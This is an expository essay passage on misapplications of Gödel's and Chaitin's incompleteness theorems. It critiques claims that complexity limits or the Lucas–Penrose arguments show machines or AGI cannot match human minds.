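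The logician Torkel Franzén collected many arguments of this kind in *Gödel's Theorem: An Incomplete Guide to Its Use and Abuse* (2005). He pointed out that "system", "consistent" and "complete" have technical meanings in logic and other meanings in everyday language, so it's unsurprising that people see applications of the theorem everywhere. One example is the claim that the Bible must be either inconsistent or incomplete. As Zach notes in a review of the book, the Bible is not a formal system of arithmetic, so the theorem does not apply to it.

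Even within logic, "complete" has more than one meaning. The notebook page *Gödel's Theorem* quotes the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's distinction between deductive completeness, which Gödel's theorem is about, and descriptive completeness, which concerns whether the axioms correctly capture their subject. Some axioms in a richer logic than the usual one describe the whole numbers exactly, although no machine can list everything that follows from them.

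Zach also thinks Franzén is sometimes too dismissive. The physicists Freeman Dyson and Stephen Hawking argued from Gödel's theorem that nobody will ever have a complete theory of physics, since such a theory would contain arithmetic. Franzén replied that the theorem shows only that the arithmetical part is incomplete, and leaves open whether the theory describes the physical world completely. Zach agrees that Dyson and Hawking argued too hastily, but thinks a philosopher could make good use of Gödel's theorem if they first specified what counts as a physical statement and what a complete theory should prove.

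In *misuse of Gödel's theorem*, a February 1999 message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, the logician Stephen Simpson wrote that the engineer Jerome Wiesner had testified to the US Congress in the late 1960s that missile defence would always be impractical because of Gödel's theorem. The logician Martin Davis asked for a quotation. He guessed that Wiesner had only mentioned Gödel, along with relativity and quantum mechanics, to illustrate that some desirable things are impossible, and said he would not object to that.

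Simpson replied that he had no transcript and that The New York Times had reported the hearings. He now recalled Wiesner arguing that the software would be unreliable because, by Gödel's theorem, no large software package can be free of bugs. Gödel's theorem doesn't imply this, since it doesn't settle whether any particular program is correct.

The evidence that Wiesner said any of this is weak. Simpson was writing from memory about thirty years later, and his account changed within a day. He also described Wiesner as president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology at the time, but according to Smullin (2000), in *Jerome Bert Wiesner*, Wiesner was provost from 1966 and became president only in July 1971. Wiesner did oppose the system before Congress. Eggert (1971), in *ABM Critics Defend Senate Presentation*, reports that Wiesner and two other scientists led the attack on it in 1969,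 and that a later report called their testimony "inappropriate, misleading, or factually in error". But the argument that Smullin's memoir attributes to him is about engineering, that improvements in technology would continue to favour the attacker.

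## Judging arguments from Chaitin about complexity

Arguments from Chaitin's theorem are easy to misread because people also call minds, machines and societies "complex" in the everyday sense. The theorem is about Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits.

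### The proof, with numbers

Let F be a consistent theory that includes enough arithmetic and whose proofs a machine can check. A program goes through all strings of symbols in order of length and checks whether each one is a proof in F. It stops at the first proof of a statement of the form "the complexity of w is greater than 20,000", where w is a particular string, and prints w. Suppose this program is 10,000 bits long. Most of that is the proof checker, since the number 20,000 takes only 15 bits.

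If the search ever succeeded, a 10,000-bit program would have printed w, so the complexity of w would be at most 10,000. F can prove the result of any finite calculation, so it would prove both that the complexity of w is at most 10,000 and that it exceeds 20,000. Since F is consistent, the search never succeeds, and F cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity above 20,000. The same argument works for any number comfortably larger than the length of the program.

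Chaitin compared the proof to a paradox that goes back to G. G. Berry. "The smallest number that nobody can name in under a billion words" appears to name that number in twelve words. The proof avoids the paradox by replacing the vague idea of naming a number with that of a program printing it.

Strings beyond the limit are common. There are 2^n strings of n bits, and shortening one by more than 10 bits needs a program of at most n − 11 bits. There are only 2^(n − 10) − 1 such programs, and each prints at most one string, so fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of any given length can be shortened by more than 10 bits.

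Suppose somebody tosses a coin 30,000 times and writes down the results. The chance that this string has a complexity of 20,000 or less is below 1 in 2^9,999. Anyone can therefore produce a string whose complexity is almost certainly above the limit, although F cannot prove this of any particular string.

### Ten pounds of axioms

Chaitin (1974) wanted to measure how hard a theorem is to prove by counting the bits of axioms it requires. He later wrote that nobody can derive "a twenty-pound theorem" from "ten pounds of axioms". The popular reading is that a theory cannot prove anything more complex than itself. Some people extend this to machines and conclude that they cannot understand or create anything more complex than themselves.

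Taken literally, the claim about theories is false. The axioms of Peano Arithmetic fit on a page, and the theory proves n + 1 = 1 + n for every number n. If n has a million random digits, this theorem almost certainly has a complexity of more than three million bits. Every theory with infinitely many theorems likewise proves some that are more complex than its axioms, because only finitely many strings have a complexity below any given number.

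Chaitin accepted this in 1992, as Salehi (2023) recounts in *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability*. He retreated to essentially the theorem he had already proved, that axioms of complexity N cannot prove that a specific object has a complexity substantially greater than N.

Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, traces Chaitin's image to a confusion between using a word and mentioning it. Boston has hundreds of thousands of inhabitants, but the word "Boston" has six letters. Similarly, a short sentence can attribute enormous complexity to something. The image compares the complexity of the axioms as text with the complexity that a theorem attributes to some object.

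### Does the limit measure a theory's power?

A subtler claim is that a theory's limit measures its power. The limit is the smallest number c such that the theory never proves that any particular string has a complexity above c. In 1989 the logician Michiel van Lambalgen objected that "Chaitin's mathematics does not support his philosophical conclusions". He argued that infinitely many theories of increasing strength, all between Peano Arithmetic and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, share the same limit. At the time, nobody knew whether set theory had a higher limit than Peano Arithmetic.

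Raatikainen went further and showed that the limit depends on how we number programs. He takes a string's complexity to be the position of the first program that prints it in a list of all programs, instead of that program's length. Any list will do if a machine can translate between it and a standard one. For any sound theory F with enough arithmetic, he constructs a list in which F's limit is zero:

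1. Write a program that searches F's proofs for one showing that some string has a complexity above 0 in the new list. If it finds one, it prints that string.
2. Make the new list by moving this program to position 0 and shifting the programs that came before it up by one place. Kleene's recursion theorem allows the program to refer to the list in which it comes first.
3. If the search succeeded, program 0 would print the string, so its complexity would be 0 and F would have proved a falsehood. Since F is sound, the search never ends.

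In this list every string has a complexity above 0, because program 0 never prints anything, but F can't prove this for any string. If F is ZFC, the limit with this list is 0 for every sound theory from Robinson arithmetic up to ZFC, although these theories differ enormously in strength.

Raatikainen can also make the limit as large as he likes. He assigns number 1 to a program that prints F's axioms, numbers 2 to n to programs that obviously never start, and number n + 1 to a program that prints "1". F can then prove that the string "1" has a complexity above n, although the complexity of F's axioms is 1.

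Raatikainen admits that these lists are bizarre, but he doesn't think any list is uniquely natural, and his main objection applies to ordinary lists too. The limit is the position in the list of the first program that never prints anything, though F can't prove this. For any given string, F can't rule out that this program prints it, so F can't prove that the string's complexity is above the limit. Adding an axiom that this program never prints anything raises the limit, but adding a similar axiom about a later program does not.

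This allows a weak theory to have a higher limit than a strong one. We can add to Robinson arithmetic a finite list of true statements of the form "program e never prints anything", chosen to match everything of this kind that second-order arithmetic proves up to its own limit. The two theories then have the same limit, and one more such axiom gives the weak theory the higher one. But the weak theory still proves hardly any mathematics, while second-order arithmetic is strong enough for nearly all of it.

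The complexity of the axioms isn't a good measure of power either. The axioms of Primitive Recursive Arithmetic appear to be more complex than those of ZFC, although ZFC proves far more.

Chaitin's proof shows that, for a fixed programming language, the limit is at most the complexity of the axioms plus a constant, because the search program contains the axioms. Simple axioms therefore have a low limit, but complicated axioms needn't have a high one, because adding definitions can make a theory's axioms more complicated without letting it prove anything new about numbers.

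### Attempts to save the principle

Calude and Jürgensen (2005), in *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, defend Chaitin's principle by scoring each sentence by its complexity minus its length, instead of by complexity alone. The score of "n + 1 = 1 + n" then stays low however large n is, because the sentence gets longer as it gets more complex. They prove that, in any sound theory with enough arithmetic, every sentence that scores above a certain bound is unprovable. They add that the bound depends on how we code sentences as numbers, so it doesn't measure a theory's power.

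Salehi replies with a counterexample. Suppose that a sentence S is far above the bound. Then "if 0 = 1, then S" is only a few symbols longer and about as complex, so it is above the bound too. But any theory with enough arithmetic to refute 0 = 1 proves this longer sentence, whatever S is.

The theorem can still hold only if no sentence exceeds the bound, which is true in an ordinary language of arithmetic. Calude and Jürgensen derive the bound from grammar alone. For example, no sentence contains the symbols "+ =", so sentences are more regular than arbitrary strings, and a program can use that regularity to shorten them. This works for false and unprovable sentences as well as for theorems, so the bound never identifies any sentence as unprovable.

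Porter (2021), in *Revisiting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, looks for a new defence in an extension of Chaitin's theorem by Laurent Bienvenu and colleagues. According to Salehi, Porter settles for a statement he calls "significantly weaker" than the original principle.

Salehi also constructs a measure that does satisfy the principle. It is a binary fraction with one digit for each sentence in a list of all sentences, 1 if the theory proves the sentence and 0 if it doesn't. No theory proves a theory with a larger fraction, and theories with different theorems get different fractions. But we have to know what a theory proves to work out its fraction, so the measure can't help us find that out. Salehi notes that Chaitin's limit also satisfies the principle, for a fixed list of programs. If one theory has a higher limit than another, the second can't prove everything that the first does.

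### Can a program create something more complex than itself?

For machines, a real theorem lies close to the popular reading. Consider a closed program, meaning one that receives no input and no random numbers. If it is L bits long, prints a string and stops, the string's complexity is at most L by definition. If it keeps printing one string after another, the complexity of the nth string is at most

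L + 2 log₂ n + c

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the program or on n. The reason is that "run this program and take its nth output" is a complete recipe for the string. For a 10,000-bit program, the millionth output has a complexity of at most about 10,040 bits plus c.

Even a closed program can eventually print strings much more complex than itself. For example, a short program that counts through all strings will print every one. But it reaches a typical string of 1,000 bits only after printing about 2^1000 others, so the string's position n takes about 1,000 bits to write down, which accounts for the extra complexity.

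Input raises the bound, because the output can contain whatever complexity the input has. A tiny program that copies its input can output an entire film. An AI agent receives input continually, so its bound rises with every web page, test result and conversation it reads.

Random bits have the same effect. A short program that prints 30,000 of them nearly always produces a string more complex than the program. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Does Kolmogorov complexity imply a bound on self improving* points out that almost all computers today contain a hardware random number generator.

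The bound is also very loose for large models. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, or about 6.5 trillion bits at 16 bits each. A book of a million characters, at eight bits per character, has 8 million bits. The bound would therefore allow a program the size of the model, even without input or random numbers, to print about 800,000 such books of text with no regularity.

### Complexity is not usefulness, difficulty or understanding

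A limit on the complexity of a program's output is not a limit on how useful that output can be. A string of random bits, for example, has nearly the highest complexity possible for its length, but it's useless for most purposes.

Kolmogorov complexity does not measure difficulty. If a theory proves some short statement, a short program can print a proof of it by going through all proofs in order and stopping at the first one that ends with the statement. That proof therefore has low complexity, even if it looks brilliant and mathematicians have searched for one for centuries. The program might run for longer than the age of the universe, but Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on running time.

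A program can also become much more capable without becoming more complex. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules and games against itself. Suppose somebody repeats the training on a deterministic computer, with numbers that look random but come from a short formula. The trained network is the output of a short program that takes no outside input, so its complexity is low despite its millions of weights. It still plays far better than the untrained network. This is a counterexample to the idea that a program can't improve itself without information from outside.

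Understanding rarely requires a complete description. An engineer can predict how a gas in a cylinder will behave from its pressure, volume and temperature, even though a list of the positions of all its molecules would not fit in any computer's memory. Someone who claims that a machine can't understand anything more complex than itself would have to explain why understanding the gas requires that list.

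### The Infinite Choice Barrier

Max Schlereth uses Chaitin's theorem to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is mathematically impossible. *The Infinite Choice Barrier*, his 2025 summary of the argument, defines AGI as an algorithm that performs every cognitive task at least as well as people do. His main theorem concerns a policy, meaning a program that always stops with an answer, and a set of problems that no program can list. Schlereth claims that for any margin of error, there is a problem on which the policy misses the best answer by at least that margin.

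Schlereth's proof sketch relies on Rice's theorem. Staying within the margin on every problem is a nontrivial property of what a policy computes, so no program can decide for every policy whether it has the property. Schlereth concludes that no policy has it. This doesn't follow, because such policies can exist even if no program recognises all of them. The sketch also contradicts itself. A property is nontrivial only if some program has it, so if Rice's theorem applies here, some program stays within the margin on every problem.

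The third paper in the series is about complexity. Schlereth announced it on the forum Hacker News in July 2025, in a post titled *AGI Is Mathematically Impossible (3)*. He argues that many real-world problems, especially those involving social meaning, are "formally incompressible and thus unlearnable by any finite algorithm".

An incompressible problem can have a simple solution. A list of a million random numbers is incompressible, but a short program can sort it. Schlereth would need to show that the relation between problems and good answers has no short description. Chaitin's theorem makes this harder, because calling something "formally incompressible" means claiming that its complexity is high, and no theory can prove that a particular object's complexity is beyond a certain limit. The counting argument can't replace the proof, since it applies to random strings and human life isn't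 random. Ordinary compression software shrinks English text to less than half its size, so at least the language in which people discuss social meaning is compressible.

Schlereth also writes that Kolmogorov complexity "becomes infinite" in domains where extreme outcomes are common. No finite string has infinite complexity, since a program can simply contain the string and print it. Schlereth bases the claim on Shannon entropy, roughly the average number of bits needed to record an outcome, and says it is undefined in such domains. But entropy can be finite even when the average outcome is infinite. If, for every whole number n, an outcome is at least n with probability 1/n, the average is infinite, but half of all outcomes are 1, 90% are 9 or less, and the entropy is about 3 bits.

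Schlereth also argues that a system with a fixed set of symbols can't form a concept that requires a new symbol. The example is an AI that knows only Newton's physics and therefore can't invent relative time. But new concepts don't require new symbols. Physicists explain relative time in ordinary letters and mathematical signs, which computers store as 0s and 1s.

### Schlereth's replies

In a forum discussion reproduced on the site frontpage, Schlereth replied to critics who had accused him of misusing Chaitin. He said that even a system that finds the simplest representation of something can't prove that it is the simplest, so it "has no way of knowing it's found something reusable". The abstract of his formal paper similarly uses the phrase "algorithmically unrecognizable" for insights that go beyond a system's current way of representing a problem.

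The first half of that reply is right for descriptions beyond the limit. But a system can find out whether an idea is reusable by using it again. Astronomers used Newton's law of gravitation to predict the return of Halley's comet without proving that no shorter law would work.

Others complained that he had defined AGI so as to make it impossible. Schlereth replied that his definition came from AI companies and researchers, and restated it as a system that autonomously solves "a wide range of human-level problems" at least as well as people. This definition is reasonable, but it demands much less than what his theorem rules out, which is a near-perfect answer to every problem in a set that no program can list. One commenter argued that if a few human problems really are incompressible, a machine can memorise people's solutions.

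Schlereth also pointed out that a mathematical limit needs no experimental test. That's true of a theorem with a correct proof, but the modelling assumption that connects it to real AI systems does need experimental testing. He lists a 2026 Coq formalisation, which could confirm the theorem but not the assumption.

Schlereth was asked how people can be intelligent when their brains are finite too. He replied that people are not "symbol-bound" and can act before they have a settled way of representing a problem. He gives examples, including Einstein's abandonment of absolute time, but no proof that a brain does anything a program can't.

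### What Chaitin's theorem rules out

Running a program once can show that it produces a given string, but proving that it is the shortest such program requires ruling out every shorter one, including those that run for a very long time without stopping.

For tiny programs, it is possible to prove that a string has no shorter description. People have settled which five-state Turing machines halt on a blank tape, so anyone can list the strings those machines leave behind and prove that any other string requires at least six states. Doing the same for six states would also require settling whether machines such as Antihydra halt, which is still unsolved. By Chaitin's theorem, no consistent theory can keep proving such results for ever larger numbers of states, so no general method can prove that a given description is the shortest possible, whether it describes a file, a set of measurements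 or the weights of an AI model.

A time limit removes this obstacle in principle. To find the shortest program that prints a given string within a million steps, we can run programs in order of length, each for up to a million steps, until one prints the string. This always works if such a program exists, but it quickly becomes impractical, because there are about 2.5 × 10^30 programs of up to 100 bits.

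## Applying the same argument to human beings

A limit on everything that processes information also applies to people, unless something exempts them. We can therefore test an impossibility argument by replacing "machine" with "person" throughout and rechecking each premise. If every premise is still true, the argument applies to people too. If one is now false, that premise exempts people, and whoever makes the argument needs evidence for it.

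Somebody might argue that an AI model can never be certain about a new case, because it learns from finite data and any finite data fit many different rules. People also learn from finite data, so the argument applies equally to them. Another argument might be that a model trained only on text can't understand the word "red" because it has never seen anything red. This doesn't apply to sighted people, but it does apply to people blind from birth, many of whom use the word competently. Anyone making this argument would have to explain what those blind people fail to understand.

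The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose made the best-known case for exempting people from the limit that Gödel's theorem places on every machine. They argue that people can see the truth of sentences that the machines can't prove.

### Lucas's challenge

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, argues against mechanism, the view that a machine could do everything a mind does:

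1. A machine has a finite stock of rules and starting assumptions. Anyone could write these down as the rules and axioms of a theory, so the statements that the machine can produce as true are the theorems of that theory.
2. If the theory is consistent and contains simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence that it can't prove, so the machine can't produce this sentence as true.
3. People, standing outside the theory, can see that the sentence is true.
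4. So for every such machine there is a truth that a mind can produce and the machine can't.
5. Therefore, no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

An obvious objection is that engineers could add the missing sentence to the machine, or program it to keep adding its own Gödel sentences forever. Lucas replies that the result would be a different machine. A finite rule still generates all the additions, so the new machine has its own Gödel sentence.

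Turing had already answered what he called "the mathematical objection" to thinking machines in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He pointed out that people often give wrong answers too, and that anyone who finds a question a machine gets wrong has beaten only that machine: "There would be no question of triumphing simultaneously over all machines." He also noted that people had asserted, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect is free of the limits proved for machines.

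Lucas replies that the question is whether minds and machines are the same, not which is better. He describes the argument as a game. The mechanist moves first and names a definite machine as a model of the mind. Lucas then points to something the mind can do and the machine can't. The mechanist may name another machine, and Lucas answers that one too. If he can always answer, mechanism is false.

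The logic of the game is sound. To prove that there is no largest number, it is enough to show how to exceed any number that somebody names. Lucas can therefore use a different sentence against each machine, but step 3 must work for every machine that the mechanist might name.

### Seeing that the sentence is true

Gödel's theorem shows people only that if the theory F is consistent, its Gödel sentence G is true. F can prove this conditional too, as Chalmers (1995) explains in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*. But if F is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. So people do better than F only if they know that F is consistent, and the theorem doesn't give them that knowledge.

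Quine's system ML shows what happens when people only think they know that a system is consistent. Anyone who played Lucas's game against ML in 1940 would have declared its Gödel sentence true and claimed a win, but the sentence was false because ML was inconsistent.

Lucas acknowledges the difficulty but answers that people can reasonably assert their own consistency, since they must assume it to think at all and can resolve to remove any contradiction they find. He adds that Gödel's second theorem rules out only a proof of consistency inside the system, so people may use informal arguments from outside it.

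Raatikainen (2020), in *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments*, replies that doubts about human consistency are irrelevant. The argument depends on whether people can always tell that a given theory is consistent, with the same certainty as they know that 2 + 2 = 4. They can for Robinson arithmetic, but they may have no idea whether an unfamiliar and very complicated theory is consistent.

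An example using Antihydra, a six-state Turing machine that nobody has proved to run for ever, illustrates how much Lucas's argument requires. Suppose we add the axiom "Antihydra never halts" to Peano Arithmetic. If Antihydra halts, Peano Arithmetic can prove this by working through the machine's steps, so the new theory is inconsistent. If Antihydra never halts, the new axiom is true and the theory is consistent. Anyone who can see whether this theory is consistent can therefore tell whether Antihydra halts.

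The same construction works for every program. If people could recognise every consistent theory as consistent, they could recognise every program that never halts, and they can recognise one that does halt by running it. They could then solve the halting problem, which no machine can do. Step 3 therefore assumes that people have a power no machine has, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. Koellner (2018) makes this point with the Riemann hypothesis, then an open problem, in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*. An AI model has since helped to prove it, but this settles only one case.

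In a 1996 paper, Lucas argued that the mind doesn't need to work out whether the machine is consistent, because the mechanist vouches for it by offering the machine as a model of a rational mind. If the machine is inconsistent, it is a bad model, and if it is consistent, Lucas can assert its Gödel sentence. This reply is better, but a second machine could rely on the mechanist's word as easily as Lucas does. (Any machine can likewise use the premise in Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem that a system is accurate.) A mechanist may also think that some machine matches the mind without claiming to know which one, and then she has no particular machine to vouch for.

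The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas asserts it consistently, it is false. Everyone else can see that Lucas can't consistently assert it and can say so, and a machine can print it, but nobody would conclude that everyone else has a kind of mind that Lucas lacks. The sentence is closer to the liar paradox than to Gödel's theorem, since "consistently assert" has no exact definition, so it doesn't prove anything about minds. It does show that being unable to assert a sentence about oneself is a poor test of inferiority.

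### A machine that does not know which machine it is

In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded that Gödel's theorems allow people to be machines, provided that they can't find out which machines they are. Lucas requires the mechanist to name a definite machine, but a machine can exist before anyone can identify it. For example, a correct table of which five-state Turing machines halt existed decades before anyone could fill it in.

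Koellner makes this precise using work by the logician William Reinhardt. He considers an idealised human mind and grants it great powers. Everything it can prove is true, it draws every logical consequence of what it can prove, and whenever it can prove something, it can prove that it can. These assumptions favour Lucas, since the more powerful the mind is, the easier it should be to show that no machine matches it. Added to the axioms of arithmetic and standard principles about truth, they have these consequences:

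| Claim about the idealised mind | Status |
|---|---|
| Some machine produces exactly the mathematical statements that the mind can prove | Consistent with the assumptions (Reinhardt) |
| The mind can prove that some machine does this | Consistent with the assumptions (Carlson) |
| There is a particular machine of which the mind can prove this | Contradicts the assumptions (Reinhardt) |

The first row refutes the claim that Gödel's theorem and these assumptions alone rule out mechanism. The third row is the true part of Lucas's argument. Raatikainen grants that a mechanist would contradict herself if she claimed to know with mathematical certainty both that her mind is equivalent to a particular theory and that the theory is consistent. He calls this "a rather minute victory" for Lucas, because hardly any mechanist needs to make that claim.

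### Gödel's disjunction

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded more carefully that either the human mind, even within pure mathematics, "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are mathematical problems that no human proof could ever solve. He had in mind problems about equations whose solutions must be whole numbers. Both alternatives may be true.

Koellner gives a short proof of the disjunction. Let K be the set of statements that people could prove in principle, and assume they are all true. If some machine produces exactly the statements in K, they are the theorems of a sound theory, and by Gödel's first theorem there is a true statement that this theory doesn't prove. The theory doesn't prove the statement's negation either, because the negation is false. So people could never prove or refute the statement, and the second half of the disjunction holds. If no machine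 produces exactly K, the first half holds.

Gödel believed the first half, but he didn't claim to have proved it. He thought a proof would require solving the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth. If the first half were false, he said, the mind would be equivalent to a machine that couldn't fully understand its own working, and people would mistake this inability for a sign that their minds are inexhaustible. We should therefore expect Lucas to have the impression that the mind can always outdo any machine, whether or not he is right.

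Gödel's disjunction depends on an idealisation of the human mind. Koellner points out that this idealised mind knows logical truths that contain more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. He grants this for the sake of argument but doubts that the debate makes sense in these terms. If "everything that people could prove in principle" doesn't refer to a definite set of statements, the disjunction has no definite meaning either.

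### Penrose's idealised mathematician

Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The 1994 book uses programs instead of theories:

1. Suppose that a program A contains every method people have for proving that computations never stop. If A stops when given a program q and an input n, then q never stops on n.
2. Let k be the program that, on any input n, does what A does when given n as both the program and the input.
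3. If k stopped on its own text, A would have stopped when given k as both program and input. But A stops only if k never stops on its own text. So k never stops on its own text.
4. A therefore never stops when given k in this way, so A doesn't prove what we have just proved.
5. So A didn't contain all our methods.

Step 3 relies on the assumption that A is never wrong. Penrose (1996), replying to critics, therefore words the conclusion carefully, saying that mathematicians "are not using a knowably sound algorithm". Chalmers accepts this. An advocate of AI can add that people might be using a sound algorithm without being able to know it is sound.

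Penrose thinks this is logically possible but implausible. He argues that the algorithm would have to be extraordinarily sophisticated, since mathematicians can prove things that the usual axioms of set theory don't settle. In his view, natural selection couldn't have produced it, because our ancestors' survival never depended on such questions. He also argues that mathematicians reduce their proofs to steps that anyone can see to be correct, and that a computation made up of such steps would not be unfathomable.

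These considerations are serious, but they are no longer theorems. Penrose himself suggests that natural selection might have favoured a general ability to learn and reason, and he has no separate proof that such an ability can't be computable. Chalmers adds that a brain simulation or a neural network doesn't look like a list of axioms and rules. A mathematical result guarantees that some theory matches the system's verdicts, but that theory's rules may be as complicated as the brain. People could check each step of a written proof and still be unable to check the process in their brains that produced it.

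Penrose also argues that we could know the procedures that produce an intelligent machine, even if the machine itself were too complicated to understand. But knowing those procedures wouldn't be enough to know that the machine is sound. An AI company can know every step of its training procedure and still not know whether the trained model will ever assert a falsehood.

### Are errors a way out?

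Mathematicians make mistakes, so the philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem doesn't apply. Lucas answers that human inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies". An inconsistent theory proves every statement, he argues, whereas people reject some statements and give up a belief when they find that it leads to a contradiction.

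That is a fair description of people, but it can also fit a computer program. A program that prints both a statement and its negation doesn't go on to print every other statement, unless somebody programmed it to draw every logical consequence of what it prints. This is a weakness in step 1 of Lucas's argument, which assumes that the statements a machine can produce are the theorems of a theory. Raatikainen adds that a machine by itself doesn't correspond to any particular theory. It only prints symbols, and whether they form the theorems of some theory depends on how we translate them.

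The logician Hartley Rogers suggested a machine that adopts unproved statements as axioms and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. Lucas replies that such a machine still follows rules, so we can still find its Gödel sentence. A footnote adds that this requires a program that can list the statements the machine accepts. Rogers's machine need not meet this condition. A program can list everything the machine ever accepts, but that list includes statements it later drops. There may be no program that lists only the statements the machine never drops.

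One simple machine of this kind starts with the verdict "never halts" for every program, runs all the programs in turns, and changes a verdict to "halts" when a program stops. It changes each verdict at most once, and every verdict ends up correct. If a theory is consistent, a program that searches it for a contradiction never halts, so the machine's first verdict on that program is correct. That verdict is equivalent to the truth of the theory's Gödel sentence. Gödel's theorem doesn't forbid this, because at any moment nobody can tell in general which verdicts are final. Putnam studied such machines in 1965.

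This is a problem for Penrose's idealised mathematician. Penrose accepts that individuals and even the whole mathematical community make errors, but says that these are correctable and that he is concerned with what mathematicians can perceive in principle. If "in principle" refers to what fallible people would eventually settle on, a self-correcting machine can do the same, and Gödel's theorem doesn't limit such a machine. If "in principle" refers to what people can establish beyond all doubt, the argument again needs them to know beyond all doubt that a particular algorithm is sound.

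The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that any actual person produces only a finite amount of output, which some program could reproduce. Penrose answers that astronomers also have finitely many observations of the planets, yet draw conclusions about the laws of their motion. He adds that whoever stored the right answers in the program would have needed understanding to find them. Penrose is right that finite evidence can support a theory, but the evidence here is the performance of mathematicians, which would have to favour a noncomputable mind over a computable one that sometimes makes mistakes.

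### Penrose's second argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains an argument that most of the first reviewers missed. It doesn't require anyone to look at an algorithm and see that it is sound. In the version that Penrose gives in his reply, "I am F" means that the theory F contains every method of proof that people could in principle use:

1. I don't know whether I am F, but suppose that I am.
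2. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound. Let F′ be F with the added assumption "I am F". Then F′ is sound too.
3. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ can't prove it.
4. But I have just worked out, using my own methods and the assumption "I am F", that this sentence is true. F′ contains those methods and that assumption, so F′ should be able to prove it.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

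Chalmers thinks this argument is much better than the first, and finds its weak point in step 2. The assumption that I know for certain that my own methods are sound leads to a contradiction by itself. The derivation is much like the one that undermines Fano and Graziani's formal argument about human self-knowledge. It uses a sentence S equivalent to "I don't believe S". If I know that I am consistent, and can also tell what I believe and draw its consequences, I can prove that I don't believe S. But that establishes S, so I believe it after all. The derivation doesn't assume that I am a machine, so Penrose can't blame the contradiction on that assumption. Chalmers concludes that perhaps we are sound but can't know it beyond doubt.

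Penrose replies that the contradiction disappears if the beliefs are restricted to statements that a given computation never stops. He imagines a system that asserts all and only the true statements of this kind, and that also privately reflects that it is always right. This creates no contradiction, because "I don't believe S" isn't a statement of this kind for such a system.

The example works, but the system Penrose imagines is an oracle rather than a program. Turing used the term for a hypothetical device that answers questions no program can decide. An oracle could have the certainty that step 2 attributes to people, but a consistent program couldn't, because proving its own soundness, even for these statements alone, would conflict with Gödel's second theorem. The example doesn't show whether people are like the oracle or like the program, which is what Penrose set out to prove.

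The philosopher Stewart Shapiro later found that the argument seems to apply "true" and "knowable" without restriction, even to statements that contain those words, which makes its premises inconsistent. The usual ways of restricting these words either break a step of the argument or require assumptions that a mechanist can reject.

Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, analyzes Gödel's disjunction and Penrose's argument in a system called DTK, which allows statements about truth to apply to one another without contradiction. DTK proves the disjunction but can neither prove nor refute either half of it, and Penrose's argument is invalid in the system. Corradini and Galvan (2022), in *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, partly defend Penrose. They argue that the two steps Koellner objects to are legitimate if we interpret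 the formulas as statements of arithmetic, but they still find the argument partly inconclusive.

### A defence from 2025

*Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025), an essay against the possibility of artificial general intelligence, defends a version of Lucas's argument. It starts by assuming that a program M captures everything that an ideal mathematician, H, can prove about computations that never stop. There is a computation that never stops, though M never proves this. If H can recognise that M never proves a falsehood, H can conclude that the computation never stops. So H knows something that M can't prove, and since M could be any program, no program captures H.

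The essay lists its assumptions, including that H never accepts a falsehood, or is at least entitled to trust each program under consideration, and that H's ability is fixed. It also gives the mechanists' replies and concludes that anyone who rejects the assumptions can reject the argument.

The problem is in the last two steps, which the essay describes as purely mathematical. The third step begins with "if H can recognise" that M is sound, and the next step drops the "if". To conclude that no program captures H, we would need to know that H can recognise the soundness of every program that might capture it. If H is equivalent to M, Gödel's theorem gives us reason to expect that H can't recognise that M is sound.

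*Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* also argues that people must be able to recognise sound methods, since mathematics would be impossible otherwise. Mathematicians do need to trust the particular rules they use, but that doesn't give them a proof that everything they could ever come to accept is true. The essay also says that Shapiro and other critics typically concede that mathematical insight has "non-mechanical elements", and treats this as an important admission. But Koellner, for one, gives the idealised mind great powers only to make his opponents' task as easy as possible, and then shows that their argument still fails.

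### A theorem about fallible agents

Turing said in 1947 that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (Charlesworth, 2014) quotes this remark and presents a theorem that doesn't assume infallibility. In the theorem, an agent is anything that takes in numbers and sometimes gives numbers in reply, so it could be a person, a robot or a team of both.

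Charlesworth introduces the theorem with a game. Two players receive the text of a program, and each may state whether it halts. A player who is right wins if the other is wrong. If the other gives no answer, a player who is right can win by proving both that the answer is correct and that the other will never give it.

The theorem concerns an agent A and software S that answers halting questions, perhaps badly. Suppose that, for every program, A can prove whether S gives a wrong answer about it and can work out any answer S gives. Then A can prove that S fails on a halting problem that A solves.

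The proof adapts the standard one for the halting problem. From S we build a program S′ that asks S whether S′ will halt and then does the opposite of what S answers. If S never answers, S′ runs for ever. So S never gives the right answer about S′. By assumption, A can prove whether S gives a wrong answer here. If S does, the opposite answer is right. Otherwise S never answers, so S′ never halts. In both cases, A can give the right answer and prove it.

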